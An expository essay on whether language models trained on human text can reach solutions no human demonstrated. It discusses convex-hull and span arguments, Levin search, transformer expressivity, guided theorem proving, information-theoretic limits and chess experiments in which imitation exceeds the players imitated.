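# Can a model trained on human data construct solutions that humans never demonstrated?

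## What does it mean to call human data a closed space?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly written by people. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and calls the resulting model a base model.

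Predicting text can demand more than writing it. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a medical example. A doctor's report describes a confused patient and breaks off just before the level of ammonia in the blood. The model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "elevated" and 20 percent to "normal". The next word in the report is "normal", so training slightly reduces the influence of every weight that favoured "elevated". The doctor only had to copy down a laboratory value, but the model had to predict it. Its predictions therefore improve as it learns medicine as well as the phrasing of medical reports.

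Much of the training text consists of demonstrations, which are examples of a person solving a problem or producing a piece of work, such as a worked integral, the moves of a chess game, or a short story. Training a model to reproduce the behaviour in these examples is called imitation learning, and pretraining is imitation learning on a very large scale. Developers usually add supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation learning on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and then reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes its own attempts and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a verifier, which is a procedure that determines whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Many models trained this way write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain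 of thought, before the answer.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, says in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that a language model learns from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", while an RL system learns from what happens after it acts. A verifier can therefore reward an attempt that no person ever made, whereas the target in imitation is always something already in the data.

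### The claim and its missing operation

This leads to the suspicion that a model trained on human text cannot get beyond it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes and rejects an informal version based on incentives, in which people wrote the text, so a model of those people is enough to predict it, and nothing in training pushes the model past them. The closure claim is stronger because it concerns what a model can produce at all. It holds that everything the model can produce is obtainable from the human data by the operations available to the model, and that some human inventions were not obtainable in that way from what came before. The second part is needed because if all human inventions were obtainable from earlier ideas by the same operations, closure would not be a handicap.

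The term "closed" comes from mathematics, where a set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. The even numbers are closed under addition because the sum of two even numbers is even, but the odd numbers are not, since 3 + 5 = 8. The closure of a set is everything you can reach from its members by applying the operation repeatedly. Here is what the set {2, 3} yields under five different choices.

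| Operation | What {2, 3} yields | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted averaging | every number from 2 to 3 | 4 |
| Multiplication | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and so on | 5 |
| Addition | every whole number from 2 upward | 1 |
| Addition and subtraction | every whole number, zero and negatives included | ½ |
| Any program at all | every number that a program can compute | only the uncomputable numbers |

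The data are the same in every row, so the claim "human data is a closed space" is incomplete, and much of the disagreement comes from people completing it differently.

These arguments often use two geometric notions, span and convex hull. The span of a set of vectors is everything you can get by adding and scaling them. The span of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) contains every triple that ends in 0, such as (7, −4, 0). It does not contain (0, 0, 1), because adding and scaling vectors that end in 0 only produces vectors that end in 0. The convex hull is much smaller. It contains only weighted averages of the vectors, where the weights are positive or zero and sum to 1. In this example, it is the line segment between the two points, with (0.5, 0.5, 0) at the middle.

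Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, uses a third set that lies between these, the affine hull, in which the weights must still sum to 1 but may be negative. For the same two points, it is the whole infinite line through them, including (2, −1, 0). Ord calls a prediction interpolation if the new point is inside the convex hull, extrapolation if it is outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, and "hyperpolation" if it is outside both. Ord shows that hyperpolation is sometimes possible, even though the data never vary in the new direction. Suppose all measurements lie along one line and fit the formula cos(√(x² + 400)). The 400 could be the square of a second coordinate, y, that stayed fixed at −20. Replacing 400 with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), a simpler formula that describes a circular ripple over the entire plane. A solver that prefers simple formulas can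 therefore make predictions outside the subspace that contains all the data.

Applied to human data, the closure claim has three readings:

- **Averaging.** A model produces blends of its examples and nothing outside their convex hull.
- **Composition.** A model takes known parts (words, concepts, techniques) and puts them together in new ways, but never adds a part.
- **Computation.** A model produces whatever some program could produce from the data.

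The computation reading is hard to dispute, but it sets almost no limit. As the last row of the table suggests, a general-purpose programming language makes every computable result reachable in principle. People who call human data closed must therefore mean one of the other two readings.

### Averaging, and why the hull is a poor test

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) turn the averaging reading into a definition in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They define a task as beyond a language model if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not encode, or information from after the training cutoff. They had a model generate measurements for a short circuit clamped by diodes and compared them with readings from a real circuit. Even with the full experimental procedure in the prompt, the generated voltages all stayed below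 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves linearly, and so missed the nonlinear regime. The generated resistance also matched Ohm's law to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while the real instruments were off by about 0.006 ohms.

These failures are real, but it is not clear that a hull explains them. The model had no circuit to measure, and a physicist without the apparatus would also have to make up the sensor noise and might get it wrong. A more basic problem is that texts have no inherent coordinates. Until somebody chooses a space in which documents are points, it is meaningless to talk about "the weighted average of two documents" or to ask whether a task lies outside the hull.

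Images do have coordinates, one for each pixel value, but the convex hull has worked poorly as a test for them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as falling inside the convex hull of the training set and ask how often it happens. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely lands outside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, the threshold has 459 digits.

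A point lies outside the hull of the others if it is more extreme than all of them in at least one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates this in two dimensions with dots scattered around the rim of a disc, each of which lies outside the hull of the rest. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, which corresponds to the disc's rim.

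Real pictures behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues examined the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, uses to represent each picture. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 percent of the test pictures lay inside the hull of a million training pictures. That share fell to 26 percent with 20 numbers and 1 percent with 30. Image classifiers nonetheless do well on such test pictures. Leaving the hull is therefore too weak a criterion for novelty, because ordinary image classifiers meet it routinely without doing anything we would call invention.

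The obvious reply is that pixel space is the wrong space for measuring the hull. Natural pictures may vary along only a few underlying dimensions, which curve through pixel space. For example, suppose we describe each point by a single number t and record it as (t, t²). The examples t = 0 and t = 2 become (0, 0) and (2, 4). The value t = 1 lies between the two examples, so it is inside their hull when we measure by t. But its record is (1, 1), which is outside the hull of the two records because the line segment between them passes through (1, 2) instead.

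Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) supported this reply with an experiment in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. The networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs, and represented each picture with 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. A second network, trained to compress and reconstruct those numbers, needed only eight dimensions, sometimes four, to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, the great majority of test pictures lay inside the training hull. But this doesn't justify using the hull as a criterion, because Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the nearest training examples correlated more strongly with accuracy than hull membership did.

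Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolation by the hull test but close to interpolation along the curved surface where the data lie. Freeborn also describes an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a small network to return whatever number it received. The network handled nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. As quantities, odd numbers lie between even ones, well inside the hull. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so an odd number differs in a digit that never varied during training, and lies outside the hull. The failure is evidence that networks often miss the rule a person would see, but whether it counts as a failure to interpolate or to hyperpolate depends on how the numbers are written.

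### Composition, and the span of the set of ideas

Most defenders of closure mean closure under composition. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, trace their discussion to a 2023 talk in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ranked AI creativity in three levels, from interpolation to extrapolation to invention. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, distinguish searching within a space from changing the space, and hold that current systems are strong at searching but rarely change the space on their own. Their examples of a changed space include negative numbers, which gave 2 − 3 an answer, and entropy. According to gentic.news, the computer scientist Vishal Misra similarly holds that models can use a map they have learned but cannot draw a new one.

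The version that exposes itself most to refutation is by Jeffrey Heninger, who has written on AI for the research group AI Impacts. Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, takes all the thoughts anyone has ever had, then all possible recombinations of those thoughts or their parts, and calls the result the span of the set of ideas. Heninger admits that ideas may not form a vector space and intends only an analogy. Two claims follow: people can add ideas that enlarge the span, and neural networks, however masterly at recombination, cannot. Heninger would be surprised to see AI invent any of these by 2050:

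- a new language, from a language model that has only ever seen one;
- grammar, from a classifier that has learned only to match single words to pictures;
- writing, from an image model whose training pictures contain no text;
- cubism, from an image model that has seen nothing but photographs and naturalistic art;
- quantum mechanics, from a system that has learned to fit data with classical physics;
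- hyperbolic geometry, in which a line has more than one parallel through a given point, from a model that has practised only Euclidean proofs.

To support the claim about people, Heninger argues that the world once had no thoughts and now has them, so organisms must have enlarged the span. The most concrete evidence is Nicaraguan Sign Language. A new school for the deaf enrolled 40 children in 1977 and 400 in 1983. The children arrived with home gestures but no shared language, and their teachers knew no sign language. By 1986, a visiting linguist found that the pupils had invented a language with its own grammar. Heninger reasons that a few hundred children could not have found grammar in under a decade by searching the set of possible gestures. That seems right, but the case doesn't settle whether evolution had already done much of the searching and the children inherited the result.

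The argument about networks is weaker. Heninger argues that because each layer combines the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to the result, the final output must be a recombination of the architecture, the training data, the current input and perhaps some random numbers. But the layers combine numbers, and Freeborn, describing the same construction, notes that enough layers can approximate extremely complex functions. In this sense every computer only recombines its program and its input, yet a computer searching for prime numbers can find ones that nobody has seen. The argument establishes closure under something very like general computation, which is much broader than what "recombination" usually means.

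### Moves and strategies

Heninger anticipates this problem and tests the claim on chess, where programs have long been stronger than people. Strong programs advance the pawn on the edge of the king's side in the middle of the game more often than grandmasters used to, and grandmasters have since adopted the idea. This seems to be a new strategy, which Heninger explains by distinguishing two spans. The plan lies outside the span of known strategies but inside the span of chess moves, since any plan is a sequence of legal moves. Programs find such sequences by calculating more of them, and faster, than a person can. The span of moves is larger than the span of known strategies but still small enough to search. Heninger doubts that this account of where the novelty comes from is testable, since calculation and strategic judgement may be hard to separate cleanly.

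A reply on the AI Impacts blog discusses a parallel case, the new Go openings found by the program AlphaZero. It calls describing them as recombined moves "uselessly reductionistic", because any human creation could be described that way. Indeed, every novel in English is a sequence of letters and every proof is a sequence of symbols. The blogger Sean Goedecke similarly argues that people cannot have an idea wholly separate from everything they have read or experienced either.

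Biology has the same two levels. Ord asks how evolution could produce eyes and wings when all life was once single-celled, and answers that it works on them only indirectly. Mutation changes DNA sequences, which are written in four chemical letters. These sequences specify bodies, and the environment tests the bodies. Recombining sequences and testing the resulting bodies produced things that blending existing bodies would not have.

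If a change of level can always turn an invention into a recombination, then whether an invention is "outside the span" depends on the level chosen rather than on the invention itself. Heninger concedes that this may make the thesis much less interesting, but argues that the right larger set may be hard to identify, may not exist, or may be far too big to search. The last point is strong, because there are about 10^1,415 strings of a thousand letters, and no one will find a good page of prose by going through them.

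For Cao and Yang, a new concept is worth having if it shortens the solutions to a whole family of problems by enough to justify adding it, and if it brings some previously unreachable solutions within a fixed search budget. A concept can meet both conditions even if the old vocabulary could express it at much greater length. This seems to be the most defensible form of the composition reading. It differs from what the word "closed" suggests, because a larger budget or a better search could bring more solutions within reach.

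### The data contain operations

The argument so far has treated human data as a stock of finished products, with the operations supplied from outside by whoever is making the argument. The main objection is that the data also contain operations. Suppose a text lists the 25 prime numbers below 100. Averaging them gives mostly numbers that are not prime, and joining their digits gives a larger prime only occasionally, by luck. But suppose the next paragraph describes the sieve of Eratosthenes: write out the whole numbers from 2, keep the first, cross out its other multiples, move to the next number not crossed out, and repeat. That procedure is also part of the data, and anyone who can follow it can produce any prime.

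Human text contains many such paragraphs. It includes formal systems, whose axioms and rules of inference determine which proofs are valid, including proofs nobody has written. It also includes programming languages, search algorithms, and accounts of how scientists and artists worked, with advice such as dropping an assumption to see what survives. This matters for Heninger's predictions, because each assumes a model trained without most of this material. For example, a training set of only Euclidean proofs doesn't include the idea of replacing an axiom with a rival one. If that idea were added, without any mention of hyperbolic geometry, the new geometry would follow from applying it to Euclid's axiom about parallels.

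The strongest form of the objection grants that the examples are closed under averaging, and even under recombination, but denies that this confines the model. Closure under one operation limits only a system that has no other operations, and a model that can carry out the procedures it has read about has every operation the text describes. Defenders of the closure claim must show that models cannot really carry out those procedures, that doing so takes too many resources to reach anything new, or that a purely generative model cannot tell which of its novelties are worth keeping. Richard Sutton argues the last point in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*.

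## What can be reached, in principle, from the formal methods in the data?

Suppose a model could carry out, without errors, any procedure described in its training text. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models do this, but the assumption lets us consider what the formal methods in the text can reach separately from how long they take to reach it. People tend to merge these two questions when they argue about closure.

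### Listing every program and every proof

A general-purpose programming language can express any computable procedure, so one way to reach all such procedures is to list every possible program. Programs are strings of characters, and a loop of a few lines can print every string of one character, then every string of two, and so on, eventually including every program that anyone will ever write.

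The same method works for proofs, because a machine can check them line by line. If it goes through all strings in order of length and keeps those that are valid proofs in a given formal system, it eventually produces every theorem of the system, along with a proof of each. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that this method would prove a theorem without anyone having to study mathematics. Even in principle, though, the search can't establish that a statement has no proof, because it runs forever when there is none to find.

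In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a better way to organise such a search. It applies to any problem whose solutions a machine can check, such as factoring a large number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes Levin search as running all programs in parallel and checking their outputs. A program of length l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time, so shorter programs get more time, but every program gets some.

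The running time is easy to bound if the search works in phases. In phase i, it runs each program shorter than i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits. Suppose a program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It finishes in the first phase where 2^(i−l) is at least t, so 2^i is less than 2 × 2^l × t. If programs are encoded so that the fractions 2^(−l) add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all the earlier phases together take less than that. The total is therefore below 4 × 2^l × t. This bound holds for the program with the smallest 2^l × t, even though nobody knows in advance which program that is.

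So Levin search is at most a constant factor slower than the best possible method for any given type of problem. The factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but it grows exponentially with the length of the method's program. For a program of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, the factor is about 2^100, or roughly 10^30. If the program itself needs a million steps, a machine performing 10^18 steps per second would take about 40 billion years to find and run it.

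### What a transformer can compute

These methods help a language model only if it can execute them. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems about what these networks can compute, which depends heavily on whether they are allowed to write out intermediate steps.

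A transformer that has to answer immediately can do no more than a circuit of fixed depth, because it has the same number of layers however long the input is. Complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't solve many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, although Kolaitis and Sengupta list this as unproved. A chain of thought removes this limit on depth, because the network reads its own output back in and each new token adds another pass through the layers. If the chain's length can grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer solves in polynomial time. With no limit on the chain's length, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

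The simulation uses the chain of thought to log the symbol the machine wrote at each step and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote.

These theorems describe idealized models rather than actual chatbots. They assume inputs of any length and, in most cases, numerical precision that increases with the length, whereas real models have a fixed context window. They also prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training on text would find them. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that earlier proofs often construct a transformer for one given Turing machine, within set bounds on time and memory, and that some alter the standard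 architecture. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), theoretical work finds that the power of a system built around a fixed language model depends on the external memory attached to the model and on how the system manages the context.

In practice, a model can more simply write a program and send it to an ordinary computer, so it doesn't need to be a universal computer itself. The theorems matter mainly because they strengthen the reply to Heninger's argument from the layers of a network. They show that, with a chain of thought, the architecture doesn't confine a model to any simple kind of recombination.

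### The cost of searching

The difficulty of blind search is a much better argument for closure. A proof of 200 symbols in an alphabet of 50 is one of 50^200, or about 10^340, possible strings, almost all of which are gibberish. A guide that ruled out most symbols at each step would leave far fewer strings to search.

| Live options per symbol | Strings to check | Time at a billion checks per second |
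|---|---|---|
| 50 (no guidance) | 10^340 | 10^323 years |
| 2 | 10^60 | 5 × 10^43 years |
| 1.5 | 10^35 | 5 × 10^18 years |
| 1.2 | 7 × 10^15 | 80 days |
| 1.1 | 2 × 10^8 | 0.2 seconds |

The figure of 1.1 options means that the guide gives the correct next symbol a probability of about 91 percent on average (1 divided by 1.1). The probability is close to 100 percent at many steps and much lower at a few.

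Guidance that eliminates 48 of the 50 symbols is still useless here, but reducing the options from 1.5 to 1.1 makes an impossible search trivial. Both sides can accept every number in the table. All the proofs are reachable in the sense that some procedure in the data would eventually print them, so the dispute is about how good a model's learned guidance is, and whether it stays good on problems unlike those in the data.

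A language model is well suited to guiding this search because it already assigns a probability to each next piece of text. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) adapts Levin's idea to searches guided by such probabilities. The search treats partial solutions as branches of a tree and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. It reaches a solution after extending at most as many branches as the solution's depth divided by the probability the model assigns to the whole path. For the proof above, with 1.1 effective options, that limit is 200 × 2 × 10^8, or about 4 × 10^10.

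*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) used language models to guide search on block-stacking puzzles, logic questions and sorting tasks. With a fixed number of queries to the model, the method matched or beat two standard searches. A model can't list every possible next thought, so the search samples a few, and the guarantee then covers only solutions in the sampled tree. If the sampling never produces a necessary step, extending the rest of the tree won't help. A practical search can be closed in this way even when the model gives the missing step a small positive probability.

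Better guessing alone won't overcome the difficulty of longer proofs. At 1.1 options per symbol, a proof of 2,000 symbols requires about 10^83 checks. But if it divides into ten lemmas of 200 symbols, and the searcher knows what each lemma should state, ten separate searches require only 2 × 10^9 checks in total, because the numbers of checks add instead of multiplying.

The searcher doesn't need to know which intermediate results are the right ones. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives the example of a tree with 2^100 endpoints, one of which is the solution. Halfway down are 1,000 marked points, and the solution lies below one of them. A search that first finds the marked points and then explores below each one visits about 1001 × 2^51 points, or 2 × 10^18, instead of about 10^30. That is more than a hundred billion times fewer, even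 though 999 of the 1,000 markers are misleading. In theorem proving, a marker could be a lemma that looks helpful.

Existing provers use both kinds of help. *VERITAS* (2026) combines language models with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. On a benchmark of 244 theorems, it needed an average of 4.2 to 5.4 batches of Lean checks per theorem, and a complete run cost less than one cent per theorem. *LEVER* (2026) splits a theorem into subgoals and predicts the cost of each split before working on it. With a budget of $3 per problem, it solved more problems than an agent that used the same model but kept the whole proof in one conversation. On one problem from the 1972 Putnam mathematics competition, it rejected its first split based on predicted cost alone and found a proof through the second. These systems are clearly far more efficient than blind search on the problems they solve, but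 we can't tell from their low cost whether the guidance generalises or comes from having seen similar proofs.

### Where the guidance comes from

Achille and Soatto give a theorem on how far training data can guide the search for a solution to a checkable problem. They measure information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string. The information that two strings share is the number of bits that having one saves in describing the other. The greatest speed-up available from the training data is 2^I, where I is the information that the data share with the solution, so each shared bit can halve the search.

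In the example of the 200-symbol proof, blind search faces about 1,129 bits of choices, and guidance that narrows the choice to 1.1 options per symbol leaves 27.5. The data would have to supply the difference, roughly 1,100 bits, without containing the proof. Other proofs can supply many of those bits because they share its notation and grammar, and many more because they use the same routine manoeuvres. The remaining bits are a reasonable measure of how new the proof is relative to the data. A search that can run 10^18 checks can make up for about 60 missing bits, and if it can verify a useful lemma on the way, it can make up for about 60 more after that.

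This makes the closure claim testable. Its defenders should expect systems to fail when a solution shares too little with the data, and to keep failing with a thousand times more computing power, which covers only 10 more bits. Their opponents should expect most new mathematics to share a lot with old mathematics, so that the remaining gap is often small enough to close with the computing power available. The theorem supports neither side. It limits what the best possible solver could gain from the data, but doesn't show how close a trained network comes to that limit.

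In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) proves a limit on how much built-in structure can speed up a search that learns about a candidate program only through its score, which is how much of a target sequence the program reproduces. Under certain conditions, each bit of structure removes at most one bit of searching. The hardest cases are those where many parts of the program must be right at once before the score changes. In one of Silva's constructions, a program contains a hidden binary number, and every wrong guess at the number scores zero. If the number has 100 digits, a search by score needs about 6 × 10^29 attempts on average.

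The same construction also shows how to escape the limit. A solver can compute the hidden number from the first term of the program's output with a few arithmetic operations per digit, so studying the output instead of guessing and scoring solves the problem almost immediately. Silva's system includes a method of this kind, but it works only on programs with a structure it can represent. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If they do, every fast method, whether a model or a person uses it, misses almost all of some family of sequences that short, fast programs generate.

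People nevertheless find proofs. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin stresses that each wasted bit of program length doubles the search time, yet our brains, which evolved for jumping about in trees, still prove such theorems. He suspects that we have efficient, fairly universal methods of guessing built in, though he calls this just a feeling. If he is right, good guidance for new problems is possible, but some of it may come from evolution and be missing from the text that models train on.

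Guidance also doesn't have to come from text written by people. In *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025), a model learns from a database of successful and failed derivations which inference to try next. When a prover's own attempts make up such a database, the people who wrote the axioms and the algorithm deserve some credit for the guidance, but they didn't demonstrate any of those proofs.

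### What no computation on the text supplies

Some things can't be reached with any amount of guidance or time. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, with axioms that a machine can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, so a machine that lists all the system's theorems will never reach them. Such a system also can't prove its own consistency.

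Gregory Chaitin found a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem about information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state that for each formal system there is some number L such that the system can't prove that any specific string has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than L. Nearly all long strings have a complexity greater than L, which is often no more than a few thousand bits.

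To see why, suppose the system could prove, for some very large L, that a particular string has complexity above L. A short program could then list all the system's proofs until it found the first one showing that some string has complexity above L, and print that string. The program would need to contain only the system's rules and the number L, which takes few digits to write, so it would be much shorter than L bits. But if the proved statement were true, no program of L bits or fewer could print that string. The statement must therefore be false, so a sound system cannot prove it.

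A program can easily print a new axiom, since an axiom is just a string. A model could propose adding the statement that the old system is consistent, but the old system can't prove that this statement is true. Mathematicians defend new axioms by their consequences, their elegance, or how well they fit an intended subject, and a model could learn to argue in the same way. Gödel's theorem limits what anyone can prove from fixed axioms, so it would set people apart from models only if people could recognise mathematical truth in a way that no computation could match.

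A more practical limit is which facts about the world can be learned from the text. If two worlds would have produced the same text, no computation on the text can determine which of them is real. This doesn't rule out every fact that nobody has measured, because some may follow from facts that people have recorded. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the observed motion of Uranus to work out where to look for Neptune. But the result of a coin toss that nobody wrote down can't be worked out from the text.

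The circuit experiment by Kimuya and colleagues mixes facts the model could have inferred with facts it could not. They argue that the model's failure must be structural, not a lack of information, because giving it the full experimental procedure didn't correct the measurements it invented. That doesn't follow for the sensor noise, which no procedure specifies. But the guided prompt named the diodes, and an engineer could have inferred from that at what voltage they would start to conduct, so missing the nonlinear regime does look like a failure of reasoning. A better test of construction would give the model the true readings, withhold the modified version of Ohm's law that the researchers fitted to them, and ask for a formula that predicts the next readings.

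### Whether processing can add information

A more general objection to the whole approach comes from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. Let W be some feature of the world, X the text that people wrote about it, and Y anything computed from X. Then I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W), where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. Processing the text can't yield more information about the world than the text already contains. Similarly, the output of a program never has greater Kolmogorov complexity than its input and the program combined, up to a constant. These results seem to imply that a model that only processes human data can't add anything to it.

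The theorem is correct, and it explains why unrecorded coin tosses stay unknown. But by Shannon's measure, data already contains the information about anything it fully determines. A text that mentions the number 8,051 therefore contains the information about its prime factors, 83 and 97. The same is true of a number with 600 digits, though nobody may be able to factor it. By this standard, the axioms of arithmetic already contain every theorem that follows from them, and no mathematician has ever added information by proving one. If the inequality showed that models can't produce anything new, it would show the same about mathematicians.

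Finzi and colleagues respond by defining information relative to the observer's computing power. Given a source of data and a time limit T, they consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, and pick the one that minimises its own length in bits plus the length of the data when compressed using its predictions. They call the program's length epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer can extract in that time. The average length of the compressed data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a very short one that predicts 50 percent each time. A simple repeating pattern has little of either.

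Under these definitions, a deterministic computation can add information. If one-way functions exist, a short program can stretch a small random seed into a long string that no fast observer can distinguish from coin flips. This raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly the difference in length between the seed and the string. But such a string contains nothing to learn, so the important question for the closure debate is whether computation can also add structure.

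Researchers trained transformers on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the transformers had to predict the row 48 steps later. The rules are all equally short to write down, but the results were very different. Under rule 15, the transformer quickly learned to predict perfectly, and there was little structure to extract. Rule 30 produced apparent noise, and the transformer made no progress. Under rule 54, it kept improving slowly as training continued. The measured epiplexity was high, so a short program had turned random rows into data with a lot to learn.

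Another experiment tested whether a model can learn a skill that the process generating its data never used. A program created a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The transformer received the sequence and a copy of the table with the entries for some symbols removed. The best predictor reads the remaining entries from the table and estimates the missing ones from the sequence so far. The transformers learned to do both, although the program had the full table and never estimated anything. The authors compare this to a murder mystery, in which the reader has to infer the culprit from the clues, while the novelist may have chosen one at the start.

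Learning to make this kind of inference can take a lot of computation. In a harder version of the task, the transformer received the result of applying rule 30 for four steps, but some cells of the starting row were hidden. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the network had to search blindly through every possibility.

The amount of structure in data also depends on the observer's compute budget. When transformers predicted rule 54 directly, they at first extracted more structure as their compute increased, presumably regularities such as moving patterns and what happens when they collide. But past a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the network had found the short rule itself. So when a model learns more than the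 generating program contains, the reason may be that it lacks the compute to run the program.

These experiments counter the claim that computation can never give a learner anything new, but they don't show that what the learner gains is useful. Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its relevance. In their chess experiment, they trained transformers on the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first, which forces the network to work out how the game got there. The second format had higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned from it were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

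## Can a model surpass the people it imitates with no other signal?

Imitation rewards a model for matching what people did, whether or not they did it well, so one would expect the model to end up about as good as they were. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. From a database of about a billion online games, they built three training sets by leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. On each set they trained a small transformer to predict the next character of the written game record, without showing it a board or the rules. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. On this scale, a player who is 400 points ahead scores about ten times as many points as the opponent. The model trained on players rated up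 to 1500 did not surpass them.

The two successes depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from its own predictions. At temperature T, the usual method raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At temperature 1, it plays them at those rates. At 0.5, the rates become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. At 0.001, where the chess models surpassed the players they imitated, a model almost always plays the most probable move.

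### A majority vote inside one model

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an imitator can't beat the best expert it imitates at temperature 1. With unlimited data, a perfect imitator of k experts learns the average of their probabilities. Its expected score is the average of their expected scores, (R₁ + … + R_k)/k, which is never more than the largest. At a low enough temperature, the imitator beats the best expert if and only if it would do so by always choosing its most probable option.

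For example, two players might each find the best move in some position 45 percent of the time and otherwise always make the same mistake, but a different one for each player. A model that imitates their average gives the best move a probability of 45 percent and each mistake 27.5 percent. If it always plays its most probable move, it is right every time there, although both players are wrong more often than not. A model can also surpass a single player who knows the best move and errs only by sometimes moving at random.

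Low temperature therefore works like a vote. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. If all three take their answers from the same newspaper, they always agree, and the majority is right only 60 percent of the time.

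Most groups are somewhere in between. Suppose every adviser gets the same 30 percent of questions wrong, and on the rest each is independently right six times out of seven. Each is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but adding advisers has a very different effect.

| Advisers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 30% of questions fool everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
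| 3 | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 69.9% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

Voting removes the errors that people make separately but not the ones they share. It can also lower accuracy. If three independent advisers are each right 40 percent of the time on a question, their majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time.

Shared errors may explain why the third chess model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who slips. Moves varied less in the training sets with higher rating caps, but this is weak evidence. Few positions outside the opening and the endgame recur often enough to compare, and the most popular move may be a mistake however much moves vary. The two successful models also stopped at about the same level, so the limit might come from using a small network that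 plays without seeing the board.

Chess also differs from the theorem's setting because nearly every position after about move 15 is unique. The data contain only one move for each such position, so there is no vote to count. The model has to pool moves from positions it represents as similar, so even this simple effect relies on some generalisation. Still, the gains look like the removal of blunders. In games by the model with the 1000 cap, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

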